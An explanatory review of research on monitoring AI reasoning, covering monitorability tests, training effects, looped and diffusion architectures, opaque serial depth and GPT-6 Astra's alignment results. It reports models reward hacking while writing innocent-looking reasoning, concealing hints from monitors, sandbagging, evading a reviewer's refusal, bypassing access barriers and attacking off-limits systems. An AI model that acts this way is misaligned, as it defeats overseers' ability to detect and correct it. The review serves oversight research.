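- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
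- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something researchers can check in the output, such as whether the model's code cheats.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 50 points, or 60% of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 60% of them is given a true positive rate of 1. A monitor that flags 45% is given 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The correction uses only the share of hinted answers flagged, not whether the hint caused those particular answers.

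Chance can also distort these tests. A hint that has no effect will still seem to have one on about half the problems, and the monitor loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced to this error an apparent fall in monitorability late in a large training run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They now use 60% of the samples to decide which problems count and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, too few valid problems remained in the late stages to report a score.

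### The monitorability tax

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, a monitor did much better when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A larger model does more calculation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in the activations without being written down. The team compared the models at equal capability on tests of science, mathematics and programming. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

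OpenAI calls this drawback a monitorability tax and describes it in two ways: as the extra compute needed to reach the same capability, and as the capability lost at the same compute. As an invented example, suppose a model with 80 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens to reach a certain score, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens to reach the same score. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the large model uses 80 units of compute and the small one uses 200. The tax at equal capability is therefore 150%. If the large model also used 200 units, it could write 2,500 tokens and would probably score higher than the small one. The tax at equal compute is that difference in score.

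OpenAI describes the loss at equal compute as slight and the gain in monitorability as large. However, a developer would incur the tax on every query, and OpenAI did not consider how long users would have to wait. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the training data, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

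Asking follow-up questions may be an alternative that uses less compute. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The new reasoning helped more than the new answers, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. Developers could save these questions for suspicious cases.

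Monitoring also uses compute. Larger monitors and those that reasoned for longer generally did better. Extra compute helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought, so shortening the chain might make the extra compute less useful.

### What happens when models learn to reason briefly

OpenAI varied how long models reasoned but did not test the effect of training a model to be brief. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained low-rank updates on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using three methods, ThinkPrune, GLP and L1, and tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

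To measure faithfulness, they showed a predictor model a question and the tested model's answer, and asked it to guess the tested model's answer to a similar question. The predictor guessed once without the chain of thought and once with it:

faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The questions covered seven subjects, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will leave.

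Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows some of the best and worst results. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

| Model and method | Change in reasoning length | Faithfulness (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | −65% | 29.8 → 33.1 | 90.9 → 90.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | −42% | 29.8 → 29.6 | 90.9 → 91.3 |
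| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | −29% | 38.4 → 38.5 | 91.9 → 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | −75% | 32.7 → 23.0 | 89.1 → 84.9 |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about −70% | 38.4 → about 21 | 91.9 → about 84 |

GLP slightly improved faithfulness in one Qwen model but cut it by almost a third in the other. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Qwen3-8B lost 4.6 points of faithfulness with a target of 3,000 tokens but none with a target of 512.

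Consistency matters because no explanation can help a predictor guess an answer that varies from one attempt to the next. For example, the original Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient with diabetic glucose levels and in only 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk, but this now predicted its answers poorly, and faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

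Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to inconsistency. By their estimates, it explains over half the drop in 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. With Qwen3-4B and the two shorter L1 targets, it explains only about a quarter, so the reasoning itself probably became less informative in those settings. They compared each model only with its original version, which had no extra mathematics training, so some of the inconsistency may come from that training rather than from pressure on length.

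### Why monitorability held up better

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with two intervention tests. In the first, the prompt revealed what the user believed or wanted, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had adjusted its answer to suit the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The short chains of thought still typically opened with a summary of the user's views and related the answer to them.

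The second test added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A fixed minimum length would therefore be a poor safeguard.

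Heavy compression made the misleading sentence's effect harder to detect in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the sentence. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share that the monitor judged to have ignored the sentence rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirming a medical argument, for example by writing that colleagues had "correctly" identified a bone cancer. A monitor can find the sentence in such a response and still have no reason to think it determined the answer.

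Some of the trained models also became easier to mislead. Adding a sentence that claimed doctors most often give a particular wrong diagnosis raised the original Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing it by 25 percentage points, and the GLP-trained version's by 39. Monitorability scores do not reflect this change because they measure whether a monitor can detect an influence, not how strong it is.

The same text can differ in faithfulness and monitorability because the two require different evidence. To predict how a model will answer a different question, an observer needs to know what the model relies on in general. A monitor looking for sycophancy only needs evidence from one response, and a single sentence about the user's politics may be enough. In the diabetes example, inconsistent answers ruin the prediction, but a monitor could still notice that sentence.

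A chain of thought can also leave out steps without becoming harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation, even though the text doesn't record all of it. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

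Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test long tasks in which a model uses tools and pursues a hidden goal. They considered such a test, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough. This gap is serious because developers most need a monitor on such tasks.

### Monitorability as a by-product of training

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor even when the reward does not target this. OpenAI saw monitorability rise early in two large training runs and then change little. Xiong and colleagues studied the effect in models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instructions with checkable constraints, or mixtures of these, and rewarded only accuracy and format.

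Most of the gain came early, and its size depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by up to 0.06 with science problems and 0.17 with instruction following, averaged over both models. These figures compare the best early checkpoint with the starting point, so they somewhat overstate the typical gain. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 for mathematics to +0.09 for the full mixture.

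Greater capability was not the cause, because its correlation with monitorability was weak and varied in sign between models and subjects. Instruction-following data produced some of the most monitorable models, but training the smaller model on that data alone substantially reduced its capability. Training on other subjects first and then on instruction following worked better than either kind of training on its own. It gave Qwen3-4B a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a model trained without instruction-following data.

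Xiong and colleagues also found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model was easier to monitor when trained with a tighter limit on response length. Its average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, though the tighter limit slightly lowered performance. This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. A moderate limit in training may therefore save compute and make reasoning clearer. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model and one set of mathematics problems.

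The gains may also be less valuable than they look, and Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". Monitorability tended to rise as the models' responses became less random, which fits the importance of consistency in the length experiments. It also rose as the models attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall as they attended more to their reasoning when producing the answer. Most of these tests change the prompt, so a model could score well by responding to the prompt separately in its reasoning and its answer, without using the reasoning to reach the answer.

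To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and recorded whether the answer changed too. This measure agreed closely with g-mean² on most tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the agreement was uneven outside mathematics for the smaller model.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Developers could also train for monitorability directly. One way is to reward a model when a monitor approves of its reasoning, but the model may then learn to write reasoning that looks innocent while still cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output, whatever the output is.

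Their method has the model respond to each prompt 16 times. For each response, it calculates

information = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log [ average of P(answer | reasoning) over all 16 ]

This score estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a group has four responses instead of 16. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer is equally likely given any of the four, the score is 0. The training program adjusts the score for the length of the output, multiplies it by a constant, caps it, and adds it to the task reward, without anyone having to label which responses cheated.

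The researchers tested this on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In a Python task, it could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen. In a mathematics task, the scorer accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and could get the reward for a meaningless statement that compiled. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and used another model of that size as the monitor.

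On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when only the task reward applied. The models wrote plausible steps and then gave an output that exploited the loophole. Rewarding them for passing the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. With the information reward added, cheating disappeared during training on the Python task and never developed on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, cheating became much less common but persisted.

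In an example from another version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues ask a model to work out how much of a snowball remains after it melts. Without the information reward, the model reasoned its way to 1/2 but answered −50. With the reward, it answered 1/2, which followed from its reasoning but was still wrong, since the correct answer is 1/5.

Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, from 0 to 4.

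| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

These ratings are weaker evidence than the fall in cheating. On the mathematics task, rewarding the model for passing the monitor raised the rating almost as much, even though that model was fooling the monitor.

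The method is also limited in theory, because a high score does not guarantee useful monitoring. The score combines information about the property a monitor cares about with information about everything else in the output. Reasoning could therefore contain a lot of information about how a program will be laid out but none about whether it cheats. If the reasoning carries no information about the output, a monitor can learn no more from it than from the prompt. Even when the information is there, a monitor may misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge the output it predicts.

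A model might also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. When the model was told in the prompt that the grader rewarded predictable answers, the share rose to 55%, and the information score rose by about a quarter. Anwar and colleagues consider the gaming minor because a judge model found an explicit attempt to exploit the grader in only about 1% of responses. That seems to understate the gaming a little, given how much more often the model repeated its answer.

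It is unclear how much training with the information reward reduces capability. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-OSS-120B answered 81.6% of the questions correctly when trained with the information reward and 91.4% when trained for the task alone. With the two prompts that described the grader, the models trained with the information reward scored 90% and 91%. The reward may reduce accuracy because it is higher for groups of responses in which different reasoning leads to different answers, while all 16 responses should agree on a question with one right answer.

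Training also takes extra compute, because the formula uses the probability of every answer after every chain of thought, or 256 combinations per prompt. Computing these probabilities is much faster than generating new answers, because the model can process all of an existing answer's tokens at once. After training, the model uses no extra compute per token.

Anwar and colleagues did not combine the information reward with a length penalty in these experiments. A developer who wants short reasoning that is still easy to monitor would need that test, because a length penalty may remove text that the information reward requires.

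## Architectures that reason without writing it down

Training with a length penalty makes a model write less, while a different architecture can reduce its need to write by letting more of the reasoning happen in the activations, which a text-based monitor does not have access to.

### Why hard problems make a transformer write

The main argument for relying on written reasoning comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They separate a model's propensity to think out loud, which is a habit that training could remove, from the necessity of doing so. The argument for necessity has three premises:

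1. A transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before it outputs a token. Information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token.
2. The most serious kinds of misbehaviour need more consecutive steps than that. Sabotaging a project or copying a model's weights to another computer unnoticed would probably take planning.
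3. People can understand the text. Pretraining teaches a model to use words much as people do, and by default its reasoning keeps this style.

Suppose a problem has 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes two layers. A model with 64 layers can do 32 steps in one pass, so it needs at least seven passes and has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first six.

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that this guarantees monitorability. A model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. The first premise also holds only for ordinary transformers. Korbak and colleagues warn that models designed to reason in their activations might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

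### How looping works

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times for each token. In the simplest version, it works like this:

1. The model looks up the vector for each token, as usual.
2. The vectors pass through the whole stack of layers.
3. The resulting vectors go back to the first layer and through the same stack again, with the same weights.
4. After the last loop, the model predicts the next token as usual.

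Some designs loop only part of the stack. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the number of layers a vector passes through as

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

The idea of running the same layers repeatedly goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019, and several teams have recently applied it to language models with billions of parameters. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and loops its middle layers up to 32 times. ByteDance's Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop the whole stack four times. The larger model has 48 layers, which gives it an effective depth of 192 layers. Some commentators suspect that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping.

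*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Loopie, a pair of mixture-of-experts models that repeat each layer before moving on to the next. With three layers and two loops, the order is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro's method would give 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In the paper's tests, Loopie's order performed slightly worse early in training but better after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

### What looping saves

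Looping saves memory because the model reuses its weights instead of storing new ones for every layer. It doesn't directly save compute, since running a layer again takes as much calculation as running a new one. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison would match Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion.

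They designed Loopie to win this kind of comparison. They started with an ordinary 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, then halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This roughly halved the number of activations the chips had to store during training, so each chip could process twice as many examples at once, which made better use of the chip. They used the time saved to train a larger model, Loopie-20B-A2B, which has 20 billion parameters and 27 layers, each run twice.

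The two models took about the same time per training step. Loopie was behind for about the first 600 billion tokens of an 800-billion-token run, then overtook the ordinary model and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. Four smaller pairs, with ordinary models of 0.15 to 1 billion parameters, gave the same result.

This comparison holds training time equal, but not computation. By the paper's rough count, Loopie does 1.42 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model. In training, Loopie makes up for this by using the chips more efficiently, but that gain comes from savings on activations that only training has to store. The extra computation could therefore still make Loopie more expensive to run for users, although its smaller weights need less memory.

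*Closing the Loop* (2026) reached the less favourable conclusion that, with a fixed amount of data, looping makes better use of parameters but not of training compute. Its looped model beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on all 12 benchmarks and came within about a point of a model 2.7 times its size on mathematics and reading comprehension. But the larger model did at least as well overall, used the same compute per answer, and took less compute to train.

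The number of useful loops also depends on what the looped model is compared with. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that up to 16 loops improved predictions at every model size tested, compared with an unlooped model that had the same number of parameters. Gao and colleagues compared extra loops with extra layers and found that the second run of each layer added the most, so they stopped at two. Developers who are short of memory, for instance on a phone, have a good reason to use loops, but the case for using them when compute is short depends largely on Loopie.

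### Opaque serial depth

How far a model can reason without writing anything down depends on the longest chain of calculation between two points that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the length of this chain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the model's calculation into basic operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points where it produces something readable, such as a token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point.

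Depth counts only operations that must run one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, so the addition contributes 10 to the depth. Strictly, depth is defined by the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function as the model. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so they report upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

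Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version of the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the vector length and S is the text length in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17, or 82. The table applies this to three invented models that all do 64 layers' worth of consecutive work.

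| Model | Layers stored | Layers run in total | Layers run between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, one pass | 64 | 64 | 64 | 5,248 |
| 16 layers, looped four times | 16 | 64 | 64 | 5,248 |
| 16 layers, one token written after each of four passes | 16 | 64 | 16 | 1,312 |

The looped model has the same opaque depth as the ordinary 64-layer model, so looping doesn't by itself make a model more opaque. Looping is a concern because it makes depth easy to add. Going from four loops to 16 would raise the opaque depth to 20,992 without adding any weights.

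The model that writes between passes has a quarter of the opaque depth, but it carries forward much less information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. The vector passed between loops has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Writing a token therefore discards nearly everything in the vector, which gives developers an incentive to move away from text.

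Some designs reason without writing tokens between steps. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input and repeats this for many steps. A version that took 1,000 such steps would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass.

### What counts as readable

These numbers depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a point, or looking at how training shaped it. Sheffield and colleagues chose a specific and fairly permissive form of the second approach, which lets developers work out the depth before training begins. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

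- Pretraining taught the model to produce text, or another medium people understand, at that point.
- Later changes have not added outputs whose meaning did not come from pretraining, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

This rule does not account for the quality of the text, so the depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish. The measure therefore shows only what an architecture allows, and developers still need to test monitorability directly.

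The depth measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two small normalisation routines, each about 100 operations deep, which add 12,200 in total. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can do hardly any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition. The measured depth also depends on which operations are counted as basic. They calculate a depth of 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. They recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

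Under the Redwood measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, the depth of ordinary transformers will double only every three or four years, so even doubling it by looping would match three or four years of growth.

### A way around the limit

For most looped models, opaque depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, but this limit depends on how the model stores attention keys and values. Normally each loop has its own store, so the first loop at a new position can read only what the first loop computed at earlier positions. Geiping and colleagues proposed a version of Huginn in which loops share a store, which saves memory.

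If the loops share a store, the first loop at one token may be able to read what the fourth loop computed at the previous token. A result can then pass through four loops at one token and four more at the next. The model still writes a token each time, but the calculation can bypass it, so the text need not reflect the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. In the 16-layer example, 1,000 tokens could allow a hidden path of up to about 64,000 layers instead of 64. A small number of loops per token is therefore reassuring only if each loop has its own store.

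### What models can do without writing

Opaque depth limits what a model could do without writing, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to do. Researchers can test that by making the model answer immediately. A no-CoT time horizon is the length of task a model can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimated these horizons for frontier models.

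*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites this work as evidence that no-CoT horizons have been getting longer. It also cites studies in which recent models combined several facts in a single pass and did better at mathematics when given meaningless filler tokens before the answer. Unwritten reasoning is therefore growing even in models that produce text one token at a time. Since the depth of open models has grown slowly, the gains may come mostly from better use of existing depth.

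Sheffield and colleagues support such tests but think the results are hard to interpret. A model may fail because it can't do the task without writing, or because the prompt didn't bring out an ability it has. Fine-tuning on similar tasks could settle this, but might also teach the model something new. Developers also can't measure a time horizon until they have trained the model, but they can calculate depth from its design.

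### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models depart further from ordinary transformers, because they work on many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from its Gemma 4 26B A4B model, fills a "canvas" of 256 tokens as follows:

1. The program fills the canvas with random tokens.
2. The model processes the whole canvas and predicts a token for every position. Attention works in both directions, so later words can influence earlier ones.
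3. The program keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. For each position, it also passes on a blend of the vectors for all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the blend is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the predictions settle, and the model then starts on the next canvas.

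This usually takes 12 to 16 rounds, with a maximum of 48. An ordinary model would need 256 sequential passes to write the same amount of text. Each round processes all 256 positions, so the method can reduce waiting time but not total calculation.

The blended vectors are the problem for transparency because people can't read them directly. If they count as unreadable, a hidden calculation can run through all 48 rounds, and the upper bound on DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the ordinary Gemma model's bound of 21,235. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

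The same calculations give Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, a bound on opaque depth well above the 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary "dense" model. This raises doubts about the suggestion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than dense ones, which would make them both more efficient and more transparent.

### How transparent is DiffusionGemma?

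Engels and colleagues tested whether the blended vectors are readable. They first reduced each vector to a few candidate tokens to see whether the model needed the rest. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not change when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. Nearly everything the model needs to pass between rounds therefore fits into a short list of tokens.

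A short list of words could still be a code, so the team ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the candidates in each round with the final text. With the 3% cut-off, over 85% of the candidates, even in the earliest rounds, matched or resembled a final token within ten places of their own position. The model was mostly passing on guesses about what to write. In later rounds, the top-eight lists contained many unrelated tokens. These were probably noise, but the team couldn't rule out that they carried hidden information.

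The researchers then used OpenAI's monitorability tests to compare DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma model. The two had similar scores, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. But most of its answers filled many canvases, which it writes one after another like an ordinary transformer. The researchers also had to leave out several tests, including the only one that checked the output for misbehaviour, which they dropped because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

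A person can read each round without understanding how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues call the ability to read each round variable transparency and the ability to understand the process algorithmic transparency, which they found harder to achieve. In one example, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model's early predictions mixed two versions of the sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. It then wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself is excluded.

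Another example is more worrying for monitoring. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some attempts, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was essential to the calculation but missing from the finished text, so a monitor would have had to read the intermediate rounds to find it.

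DiffusionGemma kept most of the transparency of an ordinary model, partly because its blending step keeps the vectors close to those of real words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, could make the vectors much harder to read.

The Redwood measure still counts DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because pretraining did not give the blended vectors a meaning that is clear to people. Sheffield and colleagues want to use the measure to flag models before anyone trains them, and they accept that some flagged models will turn out to be readable. Engels and colleagues had a finished model, so they could check whether it was readable.

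### Are looped models harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested this directly on Ouro, which can run with different numbers of loops without retraining. In five of their eight tasks, the user's message included a correct guess at the answer. The model was told in the prompt to use the guess without revealing it, and a monitor checked the chain of thought for signs that the model had relied on it. The table shows results on three tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with its usual four loops and with eight.

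| Task | Monitorability (%) | Correct answers (%) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 → 41.8 | 54.0 → 49.0 | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 → 23.6 | 52.4 → 59.3 | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4 → 43.6 | 64.2 → 56.7 | 7,693 → 8,033 |

Monitorability fell even though the model wrote slightly more, so shorter reasoning was not the cause. In one logic puzzle, the text mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops, and never with eight. On the other five tasks, extra loops barely changed what the monitor could find in the chain of thought.

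The test has limits. The developers trained Ouro with four loops, so running it with eight takes it outside its training conditions. The model is small, and the researchers used only four answers per question to estimate whether the guess had an effect. The drops also appeared when the prompt told the model to hide something, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaves without that instruction.

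Comparisons between different models did not show the same problem. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, had an average monitorability of 78.8% when told to conceal the guess. Six ordinary models of similar size or depth scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. This counts against the idea that looped models are always harder to monitor, but it is weak evidence that looping is harmless, because the models also differ in training data and ability.

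Looping might make some internal states easier to read. Models such as Ouro can stop after fewer loops on some tokens, so the vector at the end of each loop has to be good enough to predict a token. A researcher can apply the model's output matrix to that vector and read the current prediction. The middle layers of an ordinary model don't have to produce vectors that work this way. Loopie would not have this advantage, because it finishes all the repeats of one layer before starting the next and has no complete prediction until the end.

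Some related evidence supports this view. Engels and colleagues describe work on CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into vectors. Researchers could decode intermediate steps by translating the vectors into tokens, and changing the vectors changed the model's behaviour as expected. But a best guess at the next word may reveal little about the plan behind it. Sheffield and colleagues expect models that do a lot of hidden reasoning to develop less human ways of thinking, such as following several lines of thought at once. They also doubt that tools for reading activations will soon be ready to replace written reasoning.

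## GPT-6 Astra: better aligned and harder to monitor

The tests of looped and diffusion models used systems much smaller than the ones leading firms sell. The same questions arose about a frontier model when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. Astra's design reportedly also saves compute, so its release bears on efficiency, interpretability and alignment together.

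### What OpenAI has confirmed about the design

In the week of the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that the loop covers only part of the network.

OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also wrote that Astra's hidden serial depth was not substantially greater than that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

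These replies imply that Astra loops some layers, but not how many layers or how many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes the training only in general terms and leaves out the architecture. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

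The efficiency gain is just as uncertain. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Such figures depend on what the comparison holds fixed, since looping reduces memory use more directly than it reduces computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that the second pass in Nanbeige4.2-3B almost doubles the compute per token. Outsiders cannot work out what Astra's loop saves without knowing its details.

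OpenAI also monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, by both customers and staff, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

### Better aligned on most tests

In OpenAI's largest alignment test, researchers replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each write that turn again, while a language model imitated the responses of the software tools. A monitor graded the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking.

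The table shows the results along with those of several smaller tests. Sol and Astra both ran at maximum reasoning effort in the tests with the reviewer, the barrier and the off-limits system.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Simulated coding tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 (%) | 19.46 | 13.62 |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal (%) | 5 | 0 |
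| Worked around a warning or an access barrier (%) | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked an off-limits system when a security task was too hard (%) | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused unintended harm in workplace software, default settings (%) | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Severe flags were rare for both models, but Astra received 53% fewer than Sol (0.063% of tasks, compared with 0.135%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both models had the same underlying rate, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 flags, and the actual gap was 39. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

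Astra also resisted manipulation better than Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, planted malicious instructions in material that the models read while working. The attacks' estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

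These results show no sign that alignment reduced capability, but they cannot tell us the size of any alignment tax. Measuring that would require comparing Astra with a version of Astra that had not had the same safety training, and Sol is a different model.

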